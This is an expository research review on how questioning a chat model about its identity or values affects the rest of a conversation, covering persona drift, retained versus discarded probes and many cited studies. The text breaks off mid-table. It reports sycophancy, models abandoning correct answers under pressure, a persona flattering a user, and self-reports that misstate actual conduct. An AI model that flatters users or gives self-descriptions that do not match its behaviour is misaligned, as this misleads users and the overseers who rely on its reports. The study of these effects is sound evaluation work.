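# How asking a language model about its identity or values changes the rest of the conversation

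## How a question about identity enters the rest of a conversation

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to reply to messages, usually as a helpful assistant, though a user or a company can assign it another role, such as a tutor or a character from a novel. The character a model presents, default or assigned, is its persona. To find out whether a persona lasts through a long conversation, researchers often ask the model "Who are you?" or "What do you value?" after some number of messages and compare the answer with an earlier one.

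A question of this kind, about the model's identity, values or inner state and asked during a conversation, is a probe. (Many papers also use the word for a score computed from a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes text. "Activation readout" is a less confusing name for that.)

Asking a language model about its identity or values may change the rest of the conversation. Social scientists study similar effects in people. The question-behavior effect is that asking someone about a behavior can change how often they later do it. Panel conditioning occurs when earlier rounds of a repeated survey change respondents' later answers or even their lives. A question's effect on later behavior is easier to trace in a language model because it runs through the text of the conversation.

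### The transcript as input

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and an ordinary conversation does not alter them. What the model has to go on is the transcript. Each time the user sends a message, the application gives the model everything again: the system message (the operator's instructions, which may assign a persona), all earlier user messages, all earlier replies, and the new message. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write this as

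rₜ = f(p, hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

where rₜ is the reply at turn t, f is the model, p is the system message, uₜ is the user's current message, and hₜ₋₁ is the list of all earlier user messages and replies. A turn is one user message together with its reply.

Suppose a researcher asks a probe question at turn 5. In a retained probe, the question and answer stay in the conversation as part of h₅, h₆ and so on, so the model computes every later reply from text that contains them. For a discarded probe, the researcher instead copies the transcript as it stood after turn 4, asks the question in the copy, records the answer and deletes the copy. The original conversation continues from h₄, which does not contain the probe, so the probe cannot affect any later reply.

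Models can take in only so much text at once, and some applications shorten or summarize old messages when a conversation gets long, so a retained probe can shrink or disappear. The user also sees the answer to a retained probe, and if they react to it, their reaction influences the rest of the conversation too.

The probe may have little effect even though it is in the input, since thousands of words may follow it and the model may give it almost no weight. But small features of a transcript can matter a good deal. In *SPASM*, a system for generating synthetic dialogues between two models, Luo and Laban (2026) changed only the labels on past messages, so that each model received its own lines marked as its own and the other's lines marked as its partner's. When GPT-4o-mini talked to itself under the usual labels, human annotators found "echoing", in which one model slips into its partner's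 role, in 82% of the conversations they checked. They found none under the new labels. Relabeling a whole history is a much bigger intervention than adding one question, but the result makes it hard to assume that a passage in which the model states its own values will have no effect.

### Persona drift, and two ways to look for it

Persona drift occurs when the model's answers or conduct move away from its starting persona as the conversation goes on. Conduct means what the model does in ordinary turns, as opposed to how it answers probe questions about itself.

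Suppose a system message tells a model that it is Marta, a copy editor who names every fault and never flatters. A user pastes in a job application one paragraph at a time, and for the first four turns Marta finds four or five faults in each. At turn 5 a researcher asks, "What matters most to you?" Marta answers, "Clean sentences. I'd rather annoy you than let a bad one through." The user then gets discouraged and mentions a string of rejections. By turn 12 the paragraphs are just as bad, but Marta is praising them and correcting only one thing in each. At turn 15 the researcher repeats the question, and Marta answers, "Clean sentences, even if you don't enjoy hearing about them." At turn 16 the user pastes in another weak paragraph, and Marta calls it strong and changes only the position of a comma.

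Her answers have held steady while her conduct has drifted a long way.

Over long conversations, an assigned persona tends to drift back towards the model's default one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and ran dialogues of more than 100 turns. The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their consistency in the role all declined, and their scores on a personality inventory moved towards those of the same models with no persona. The default persona can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this from activations during ordinary turns, without having to question the model. It found drift away from the assistant character most often in philosophical and therapy-like conversations, while models generally stayed in character in coding conversations.

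### Reactivity in answers and reactivity in conduct

Reactivity is any change in later answers or conduct that results from having asked. More exactly, it is the difference in some later outcome Y between conversations that contain a retained probe and otherwise identical conversations that do not:

reactivity = average of Y with the probe − average of Y without it

The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so two runs of the same conversation will differ even without a probe. Measuring the probe's effect therefore requires averaging over many runs. Comparing turn 5 with turn 15 in one conversation does not isolate that effect, because ten turns of talk about rejections would have had their own effect.

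In an imagined version of Marta's conversation without the probe at turn 5, the user sends the same messages and her editing softens as it did before. At turn 15 the researcher asks for the first time what matters most to her, and this time she answers, "That you feel confident enough to send this." At turn 16 she calls the weak paragraph strong and moves a comma.

The probe at turn 5 therefore changed the answer at turn 15 completely but did not affect the editing at turn 16. This result is plausible because the question at turn 15 repeats the one at turn 5 word for word, and the transcript already contains an answer to it. A pasted paragraph does not prompt the model to repeat that answer. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that an early probe keeps Marta in character, but the job applicant would get the same flattery with or without the probe. A probe might also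 make the editing stricter for a few turns without changing the next answer to the question.

A model's answers about itself can stay nearly the same while its conduct changes. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told five models to play students with differing levels of ADHD-related traits and had each talk about the school day for nine turns. After turns 3, 6 and 9, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three other models, which had not seen the persona instructions, rated its conduct over the preceding three turns. Both scores ran from 0 to 36. In free conversation, for the students with the strongest traits, the self-report changed by 0.1 points between the first and last checkpoints, while the conduct rating fell by 4.0. For students with moderate traits, the self-report fell by 0.3 and the conduct rating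 by 2.8.

These figures may overstate how much of the persona was lost, because the raters could score only what came up, and the simulated student had fewer chances to seem inattentive when the conversation moved away from lectures and homework. In a second version, fixed questions kept returning the model to specific school situations, and the rating for the strongest traits fell by only 0.1. The smaller drop could mean that the model had lacked chances to show the traits in the first version or, as the researchers note, that the questions drew the traits out again. In either case, the model's steady self-reports were a poor guide to what a person talking to the simulated student would have seen.

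### Where existing studies put their probes

None of this is evidence of reactivity, because the questionnaires in the school study were discarded probes. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave each questionnaire in a separate branch, then resumed the conversation from the point before it. This arrangement is common, though it is not always easy to tell from a paper whether it was used.

SPASM is a case in point. Its drift test uses three questions: what values or principles guide the persona's decisions, how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. The model answers them once before the conversation starts and again at set points during it. Luo and Laban convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compute

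drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer at the start, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding. The score is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and can in principle reach 2. In the main text Luo and Laban write only that they re-issue the questions, which leaves open what happens to the answers. An appendix settles it: they send the questions in a separate call that contains the persona and the history so far, "without affecting the ongoing interaction". The probes are discarded, and the drift score concerns answers only. (Echoing, which the annotators judged from the dialogues themselves, is a measure of conduct.)

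Luo and Laban took the idea from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), whose probe questions work differently. In that paper, each system message comes with a question and a small program that scores the reply from 0 to 1. For example, a model told to be joyful at all times has to describe its most disappointing experience. A model told to reply in French has to say what it would do as a tourist in London, and the program checks the language of the reply. These questions sample the model's behavior rather than asking it to describe itself, so a good score on them means something different from a good score on SPASM's questions.

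Luz de Araujo and colleagues also discard their test questions. They cut each finished dialogue off at ten points and attach each question to a fresh copy of the dialogue up to that point. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) do the same with long coding sessions because, they write, a question left in the session would "confound drift with measurement effects".

Other papers are less explicit. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, collected self-reports at turns 6, 12 and 18 of 18-turn conversations with seven models, but does not state whether the questionnaires stayed in the transcript. Self-reports for the strongest persona rose by 0.2 points while rated conduct fell by 3.5. If the questionnaires stayed in, a model at turn 18 could have repeated its answers from turn 6, and part of the stability in self-reports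 would be an artifact of asking. Copying seems unnecessary to explain that stability, because self-reports were about as flat in the school study, where the models never saw their earlier answers, although the persona description did remain in the system message throughout. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in length and partly in models, but it means that steady answers to a question that stays in the transcript are weak evidence that the first answer caused the later ones.

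*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is harder to classify because it does not state outright that the models' questionnaire answers were dropped from the conversation. The researchers had pairs of models talk through 36 themes and applied fourteen psychological questionnaires, ten times each, to snapshots of the conversation after themes 12, 24 and 36. The snapshots and the repetition suggest that the answers were dropped.

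The conversations themselves were in effect full of retained probes, because the 36 themes were questions about the models' lives, values and feelings, and those questions stayed in the history along with the answers. Larger models drifted more. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 23 of 40 questionnaire scales showed no significant change, compared with 7 in the largest. Choi and colleagues think this is because larger models make up details about themselves and then treat those details as facts about who they are, whereas small models more often reply that they are only an AI. If they are right, this would be a form of reactivity, but the study cannot confirm it because no pair of models had a conversation of the same length about something else.

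*Persistent Personas?* comes closest to that comparison. In half of its dialogues, the user interviews the character, for example by asking it to talk a little about itself. The other half are ordinary tasks such as recipes and travel plans. Persona fidelity within the dialogue fell less in the interviews. That might be because questions about the character help the model stay in character, or because an interview gives the model more chances to show the persona than an ordinary task does. Results on the discarded test questions somewhat favor the second explanation, since the models got worse over time at following instructions specific to each character in both kinds of dialogue, with no significant difference between the two.

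Discarding the question is the right choice for measuring drift alone, but the resulting figures then describe conversations in which the model's input doesn't contain the question. When a user in a real chat asks what the model cares about, the question stays in the input as the conversation continues.

### Three views of what a probe does

The findings suggest three ways a probe might affect the rest of a conversation, and a single probe could have all three effects. These explanations are reconstructed from scattered results, and researchers have not declared them as schools of thought.

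- **Anchoring:** earlier answers bind later ones, so that a Marta who has once put clean sentences first goes on answering, and perhaps editing, to match.
- **Re-grounding:** a probe restores a drifting persona, so that the question at turn 15 returns Marta to the character in her system message and the editing at turn 16 gets stricter.
- **Displacement:** a probe disturbs the state that researchers want to record, so that Marta's answer at turn 15 reflects an internal state that the question itself helped to produce.

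Re-grounding differs from the effect of a reminder, which is inserted text that states the model's persona. A probe is only a question, so the model has to supply the description itself. If Marta's persona has already slipped, the answer she adds to the transcript may be wrong.

Unlike the other two, displacement does not require the probe to stay in the conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) kept their questions out of all later turns and still found that asking shifted the activation readout when the model began to answer.

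## The view that earlier answers bind later ones

Anchoring can happen only if the probe stays in the transcript, where the model reads its earlier answer again. There is good reason to expect that answer to influence later ones, because language models learn to continue text, and in most text people stay roughly who they said they were. A character who announces on page 10 that she never flatters anyone will usually still be blunt on page 50. Similarly, Marta's line "I'd rather annoy you than let a bad one through" is evidence about how she will go on, and a model that predicts text well will use it.

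The system message is also evidence about the speaker, but the model's answer is more recent and is labeled as the model's own words. The answer can also be more definite. Suppose the system message contains no ranking of honesty and kindness. If a user asks which matters more and the model picks honesty, every later reply continues a conversation in which the assistant has put honesty first.

Choi and colleagues described a process like this when they suggested that large models drift more because they invent details about themselves and then treat those details as facts. Survey researchers have proposed a similar effect in people, called self-generated validity. The argument does not depend on discomfort at self-contradiction, although psychologists have looked for signs of cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o.

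Marta seems more likely to repeat an answer than to apply it in her editing, but people who rely on a model's conduct need to know about the editing.

### Stated intentions and later conduct

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire and then a task. In some runs, both were in one conversation, so the model could read its own ratings while it did the task. In others, they were in separate conversations with the same sampling settings and system message.

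The study used four tasks. The first measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. A model answered 52 moral dilemmas with "yes" or "no", then saw each one again with the user suggesting the opposite of its first answer. Its score was the share of answers it switched. The second measured honesty. The model answered 30 knowledge questions and rated its confidence in each answer twice, when giving it and after seeing it again. The third was a 20-round card game in which turning over more cards could win more but also raised the chance that a loss card would wipe out the round. The fourth measured implicit bias by having the model sort words such as "peace" and "violence" under two social groups.

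The questionnaires came from the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's intentions about a particular act predict that act better than their general personality does. Each item named a policy, and the model rated its agreement from 1 to 7. Each task had two policies. In the sycophancy task, half the runs asked about independent judgment ("I intend to follow independent judgement consistently") and half asked about deferring to the user when uncertain. With 27 combinations of settings for each policy, each model had about 54 runs per task.

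Kocielnik and colleagues scored how well each model's conduct fitted the policy in the items, then correlated that score with the ratings across the model's runs. The correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that runs with higher ratings tended to fit the policy neither better nor worse than runs with lower ratings.

| Task | What the model rated | r in one conversation | r in separate conversations |
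|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the task were separated, the link between ratings and conduct disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. The link also weakened in the card game, but the drop was small enough to be chance. In the implicit bias task, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it in both arrangements. A model's sycophancy ratings in one arrangement predicted its ratings in the other fairly well (r = 0.59), but its sycophantic conduct in one did not predict its conduct in the other (r = −0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues take a link that remains after separation as a sign that something lasting in the model shapes both the ratings and the conduct. They attribute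 a link that disappears to the questionnaire's presence in the text.

This looks like strong anchoring, in which a model states an intention and then acts on it because it can read the statement. But the averages cover very different models. In separate conversations, the honesty correlation was 0.86 or more for three models and 0.15 or less for seven. Even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read its ratings, its conduct fitted a policy worse in the runs where it endorsed the policy more, with correlations of −0.40 on sycophancy and −0.73 on honesty. A simple pull towards its earlier statements would not produce these negative correlations.

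Assigning personas did not restore the lost correlation either. Giving the models 30 persona descriptions made their ratings more consistent between conversations, but the sycophancy correlation in separate conversations rose only to 0.09.

### Whether the answer or the wording does the work

Kocielnik and colleagues write that "asked to evaluate a policy, models tend to adopt it", a description that hardly mentions the model's answers. If the policy's appearance in the text is enough, it might not matter whether the model rated it a 2 or a 7. In an ordinary conversation, a user's question such as "Do you put honesty first?" would then cause most of the effect before the model replies.

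According to the appendices, the models switched to the user's answer in 55% of cases when the conversation contained no questionnaire. They switched in 0% after questionnaire items about independent judgment and in 43% after items about deferring. Conduct differed much more between the two sets of runs than attitude ratings did, with an average gap of 7.5 standard deviations compared with 0.9.

Those two sets of runs also account for the correlation of 0.47. When plotted together, the sycophancy runs form two separate clusters, one for each policy, and the correlation comes from the gap between them. To remove the effect of that gap, the researchers paired runs that had the same model and settings but opposite policies, and checked whether a bigger difference in stated intention went with a bigger difference in sycophancy. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.02), though there should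 have been one if the models had been acting on their own ratings.

The questionnaire had another way to affect conduct. Kocielnik and colleagues write that it gives no indication of a task to come, but its introduction to the sycophancy items tells the model that it will see moral dilemmas and that "the user may suggest an answer". A model that reads this beforehand has had a warning about the test. The warning might explain an odd feature of the numbers, which is that the items about deferring did not raise switching above 55%. If models simply adopted whatever policy they read about, those items should have raised it. (The policy was to defer only when uncertain, so a model could also have followed it and still switched less.)

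The card game better supports the idea that the answer matters. In the same paired comparison, bigger differences in stated intention went with bigger differences in the number of cards turned over (r = 0.46), and it was the only task in which ratings and behavior varied together among runs with the same policy. Still, the system message or the sampling settings could have affected both, and the small drop after separation gives little reason to think that reading the ratings caused the link.

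In some conversations, the models filled in a second questionnaire that is closer to a question about identity. It was the Big Five inventory, a standard personality test whose 44 items begin "I see myself as someone who". The test does not mention dilemmas, users or deferring. After filling it in, the models switched in 17% of cases, compared with 55% without a questionnaire. In the card game, they turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9.

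Leaving a personality questionnaire in the conversation cut sycophantic switching by more than two-thirds, which is good evidence of reactivity in conduct. The answers barely predicted that conduct, however, so the result is poor evidence of anchoring. When a model rated itself more agreeable in some runs than in others, it was not reliably more inclined to defer in those runs, and the highest correlation between a Big Five trait and conduct on the sycophancy, honesty and card tasks was 0.07. The content of the self-description seems to have had little to do with the change in conduct.

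The study had no controls in which models read the items without rating them or completed an unrelated questionnaire. The effect could therefore come from the items, from the act of rating, or from doing any earlier task in the same conversation. The researchers also told the models to answer as a human participant and not to mention being an AI, so the ratings describe an invented respondent rather than the default assistant.

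### Experiments that put earlier answers in view

Other experiments better isolate the effect of the earlier answer, but their questions are mostly about facts or the quality of a piece of work, and never about who the model is.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and University College London, used questions about the latitudes of cities. A model chose an answer, received advice from a source of stated accuracy, and made a final choice. The researchers could estimate the model's confidence without leaving it any trace of its first judgment, as with a discarded probe, but this is impossible with people.

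Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and found that having chosen an answer raised the models' confidence in it and made them less likely to change it. They call this a choice-supportive bias, and it is the clearest support here for simple anchoring. But the same models also gave more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, and more than they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

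An earlier answer might influence later ones more when the question has a less settled answer. Whether a model prefers honesty to kindness, for example, may be much less settled than the latitude of a city. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared factual and open-ended questions. Three models answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail, with the whole conversation in context. On factual questions, their stated confidence did not change from the first turn to the fifth. On open-ended questions, it fell by 9.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 2.6 for GPT-5.2 and 0.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

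The contrast is suggestive, but confidence on the factual questions was already close to 100%, which left little room for it to rise, and each model was asked only five questions of each kind. The one follow-up that asked about confidence appeared once per question, at a random position, so it is unclear how there could be a figure for both the first turn and the fifth. In a control condition, the models were asked the same question five times in unconnected conversations, and Gemini's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 0.327 in the first conversation to 0.005 in the second. Gemini could not have learned anything in between, so the scoring probably has a fault. Even if the figures are correct, Claude's confidence moved away from its starting point, which is hard to describe as a pull towards an earlier answer.

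Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, ran a far larger experiment, with 75,898 calls to 11 models. The models gave yes-or-no judgments on whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which Temkit had arranged to be 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. All three kinds of history changed the next judgment. The effect was about as large after 5 turns as after 50. It was more than twice as large on items where a model's initial answers had been most divided as on items where they had been unanimous.

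Temkit concludes that models follow the majority of their earlier verdicts, but the published numbers do not clearly support this. The paper defines a positive score as movement towards the history's majority answer. The average score after mostly "no" histories was −0.107, which should therefore mean fewer "no" answers, yet Temkit reads it as a move towards "no". By the same definition, the scores for the other two histories also mean more "yes" answers. When Temkit measured GPT-4.1 Nano's token probabilities directly on the code items, the probability of "yes" rose after both kinds of history. *AMEL* is therefore reasonable evidence that earlier judgments affect later ones, but it does not settle whether they make later ones more consistent with them. The scores after mostly "no" and evenly split histories were also nearly equal (−0.107 and −0.097), which, like the Big Five result, makes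 it plausible that having any history at all has a general effect.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether another judge's earlier score affects how a model grades. The model grades an answer from 0 to 5, either with no history or after reading a previous judge's score for an earlier version. The experimenters drew that score at random from 0 up to 3.99, always below the pass mark of 4. The title gives the conclusion, that prior scores "compromise evaluation independence". Because the earlier score is random, it carries no information about the answer being graded. But it is also always a failing score, so a lower average after seeing it might mean that the model is pulled towards the number, or that it grades any previously failed work more harshly. The experiment also differs from Marta's case, because her earlier answer is her own and describes her.

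### When asking again changes the answer

People seldom repeat a question if they liked the first answer. A teacher who asks a pupil "What is seven times eight?" a second time usually means that the first answer was wrong. Models learn from text full of such exchanges, so the argument from text prediction can also give a reason to expect a different answer when a question is repeated.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Ask Again, Then Fail* that models often wavered when asked a follow-up question, even if their first judgment had been correct. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that gives a model challenging follow-ups and scores how well it keeps its answers, taking account of early stability and later recovery. They also made answers more stable by using the model's internal confidence scores when generating replies.

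Arguments can have a much larger effect. *Who Flips?* tested seven frontier models on multiple-choice questions and, after each correct answer, presented a coherent argument for a wrong one. The models gave up their correct answers in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model.

These experiments concern facts and use challenges, which differ from neutral probes. Asking "What matters most to you?" again at turn 15 presents no argument against the answer at turn 5. The question might still read as a hint that clean sentences were the wrong thing to care about, particularly if the user has just described feeling discouraged. A researcher who found a new answer at turn 15 could then mistake the effect of asking twice for persona drift.

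Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, come closest to testing neutral repetition. They asked eight models 36 questions, each 30 times in fresh conversations and 30 times in a row in a single conversation where the earlier answers stayed visible. Only the order of the options changed, so nothing in the question expressed disagreement. Some questions asked for a random choice, some had a correct answer, and some asked for a preference, such as which digit the model preferred.

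Answers became more varied when the conversation history was visible, whereas they should have become more uniform if earlier answers bound later ones. On four-option questions that asked for a random choice, GPT-4o gave its favorite answer 77% of the time in fresh conversations and 29% of the time with the history visible, close to the 25% expected from an even choice. Varying the answer is sensible here, since a person asked for 30 random digits would not say 7 each time. The favorite answer's share also fell from 68% to 39% on hard factual questions and from 89% to 68% on preference questions.

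Anchoring doesn't easily explain the fall on preference questions. If GPT-4o had repeated its first answer throughout each conversation, its favorite would still have averaged about 89% of answers, the same as its share of first answers. Something pushed the later answers away from the earlier ones. Across all eight models, the fall averaged 27 percentage points for preferences and 41 for random choices.

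Some preferences held when the question was repeated. Asked to choose between Trump and Biden as a voter in an imagined election, GPT-4o chose Biden every time, both within a single conversation and in fresh ones. Vo and colleagues take this as a sign of a real preference that repetition cannot change. In the single conversation, the model could have been copying up to 29 earlier votes for Biden, but it had none to copy in the fresh conversations and still chose him.

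When a user asks the same question thirty times in a row, the obvious interpretation is that they want variety. A drift study asks perhaps three or five times, with ordinary talk in between, so the fall from 89% to 68% can't be used to predict the result in Marta's case. It does show that having an earlier answer about preferences in the conversation can make a model less likely to give the same answer again.

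### What anchoring would do to a measurement of drift

Suppose a researcher asks a model five times during a conversation how much it values frankness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its true value, meaning the answer it would give if it could not see any earlier ones, falls steadily from 5 to 3. Suppose also that each answer after the first is a mixture of the true value and the previous answer:

aₜ = (1 − w)vₜ + w·aₜ₋₁

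Here aₜ is the answer at probe t, vₜ is the true value at that point, and w is the weight of the previous answer. With w = ½, the previous answer counts for half.

| Probe | True value | Recorded answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.94 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.47 | 0.47 |

The true value falls by 2, but the researcher records a fall of 1.53, missing nearly a quarter of the drift. If the researcher discarded the probes, the recorded fall would be the full 2.

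With this weight, the answers lag the true value by about one probe. If the drift stopped at 3 and the researcher kept asking, the next two answers would be 3.23 and 3.12, so the persona would still appear to be drifting after it had stopped. A heavier weight hides more of the drift. With w = 0.9, the recorded fall over the five probes is only 0.45, which most researchers would take for a stable persona.

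Asking less often does not necessarily help. If the researcher asked only at the start and the end, the last answer would be 4, halfway between 3 and the original 5, and the recorded fall would be 1. This assumes that an old answer affects later answers as much as a recent one does, which nobody has tested for questions about values. The closest evidence is from Temkit, who placed five one-sided judgments at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history. The effect on two small models' code reviews was about the same in each case.

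The weight can also be negative if a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. With w = −½, the answers are 5, 4.25, 3.88, 3.31 and 2.84, and the recorded fall of 2.16 is larger than the actual drift. The evidence so far doesn't even establish whether w is positive or negative for a question about identity or values. The choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues report suggests a positive weight, but the results for preference questions in *B-score* suggest a negative one.

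All of this assumes that the true values are fixed in advance, whatever the model says about them. If anchoring also affects conduct, the true values would change too. A model that said at the start that it valued frankness might stay franker as a result, and fall only to 4. Its answers would then show little drift because there was little, and the researcher would be right about that conversation. But the researcher would be wrong to assume that the model stays as frank with users who never ask.

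## The view that a probe restores a drifting persona

At turn 15, Marta tells the researcher that she still puts clean sentences first. Pages of job application and a good deal of sympathy separate this answer from her system message, but the answer comes directly before the next paragraph she has to edit. Marta keeps flattering the user anyway, but in a real model such an answer might make the editing stricter again, which would be re-grounding.

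*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that personas drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that the system message loses influence as more text follows it. A model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and the system message makes up a smaller share of those tokens as the conversation grows. If this causes the drift, a probe should help because it gets the model to restate its persona near the current turn.

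Researchers have tested restating far more than they have tested asking, and in most of the relevant experiments they insert a reminder.

### A reminder in long coding sessions

Ding and colleagues published CONTEXTECHO in May 2026 and later revised it. They collected 57 long sessions of people working with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They cut one 9,643-step session short at 12 different points and gave each shortened version to 23 models, followed by a discarded probe. Their main measure uses five probe questions, such as which programming language is the model's favorite and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to answers that disclaim personal preferences, as a default assistant usually would, and a 0 to answers that commit to a preference without hedging.

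The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, and defined drift as the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Drift was 0.30 or more in 17 of the 23 models. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it had no favorite programming language. Partway through the real session, its answer was Python, because "the feedback loop is instant". In six models that had drifted, the average gap was 0.09 on plain identity questions such as "Who are you?" and 0.61 on the coding questions. The models still identified themselves correctly, but they expressed likes and dislikes more readily.

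This drift appeared quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from almost none at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffling a session, or substituting an unrelated one, produced about the same shift. The models seem to have been picking up the tone of nearby text rather than forgetting a distant instruction. But the gap is the difference between scores after the real session and after filler of the same length, so it excludes any drift caused by length alone. When Ding and colleagues compared sessions with an empty context instead, the gap was 0.68 rather than 0.20, so length probably matters as well.

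To undo the drift, the researchers inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the probe. The exchange is a reminder, unrelated to anchoring, though they call it an anchor. The first user message says that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no experience of continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. The second asks for a one-line computer command with no introduction and gives an example. They scripted the model's replies to both messages.

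Scores rose nearly to the maximum in almost every model. These are the averages for four Claude models:

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Real session plus reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

In a larger test on Claude Sonnet 5, scores were still near the maximum even 100 assistant messages after the reminder. The same statement about identity worked slightly less well in the system message than in a recent user message, as the re-grounding view would predict.

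### Whether the reminder restored anything

The reminder nearly gives the model the answers to the test. One question asks about a favorite programming language, which is close to an aesthetic preference, and the model has just read in the reminder that it has no aesthetic preferences. It can score 3 on that question by following the reminder, without recovering a persona.

The table supports this reading. If the reminder had restored the persona, each model should have returned to roughly its score after filler. Opus 4.1 had not drifted, yet its score tripled, and Sonnet 4.5 ended at twice its filler score. In the larger test, Sonnet 5 had drifted by an average of 0.17 points, and the reminder raised its score by 1.37, about eight times the drift. The reminder gave these models a stricter persona than they had started with.

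It's unclear whether Sonnet 5 had drifted. Ding and colleagues had five models judge its answers across the sessions, and the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 depending on the judge. Combining two of the judges gave a gap that could easily be zero. However, the judges agreed on which models drifted more than others, and counts of hedging and opinionated phrases, which need no judge, showed the same broad shift in the first session. Some models probably do drift, but how much is uncertain. The judges' disagreement is too small to explain the rise after the reminder.

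Some of the rise had nothing to do with identity. The researchers tested placebos that had the same four-message shape as the reminder but said nothing about the persona. In one, the user asked for bare unit conversions, and the scripted answer to a sample question was "2000". On a subset of ten sessions, Sonnet 5 scored as follows:

| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
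| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder | 2.91 |
| Reminder's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half of the reminder's effect. A short, tidy exchange on any topic seems to move a model partly away from the tone of a long session. A probe is also a short exchange about something else, so it might have a similar effect even if the model's answer is empty or wrong.

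There is a little evidence against this. Before each probe, Ding and colleagues told the model to set the coding task aside for an unrelated question. When they dropped that introduction in a test on Sonnet 4.5, the model's score rose from 0.66 to 0.92. So announcing a change of subject had not brought back the default assistant, and it may have made the answers slightly more personal. Unlike that introduction, the placebos also contained instructions to be brief and model answers that followed them.

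Repairing a model's description of itself did not repair its conduct. One test asked for a single command with no introduction, which models often failed to give after a long session. With only the statement about identity, probe scores reached about 3, but the models followed the format only about 30% of the time. With only the sample command, which did not mention the persona, they followed the format about 95% of the time, but their answers about themselves did not change.

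The sample command closely resembles that test, so the researchers also tried four formats that were not in the reminder, such as a table of six records in an exact layout. Sonnet 5 complied in 82.1% of cases with nothing inserted, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. After another 100 messages, compliance had fallen most of the way back in both groups, but the reminder's effect on probe answers had not faded, so a researcher who relied on probes would have concluded that the correction was still working.

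### Reminders that last for one reply

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured conduct directly. Their setup builds on the school study by Gonnermann-Müller, who is also a co-author of this paper. A model again plays a student with strong or moderate ADHD-related traits, this time talking with a friend. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's.

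After every four messages, all four models rated the student's behavior on 18 symptoms without seeing the persona text, giving a total score between 0 and 54. The friend, played by another model, was told to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, which gave the student regular chances to show the traits. Even so, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 when the researchers did not intervene.

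The researchers tried three kinds of inserted text. The first repeated the entire persona description. The second was a two-sentence reminder that began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" but did not describe the persona. For the third, a separate model compared the student's recent ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the behaviors that had changed. The researchers inserted the first two either on a fixed schedule or whenever the ratings had moved far enough, and the choice of timing made no clear difference overall. They inserted the third only when the ratings had moved.

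| Text inserted | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
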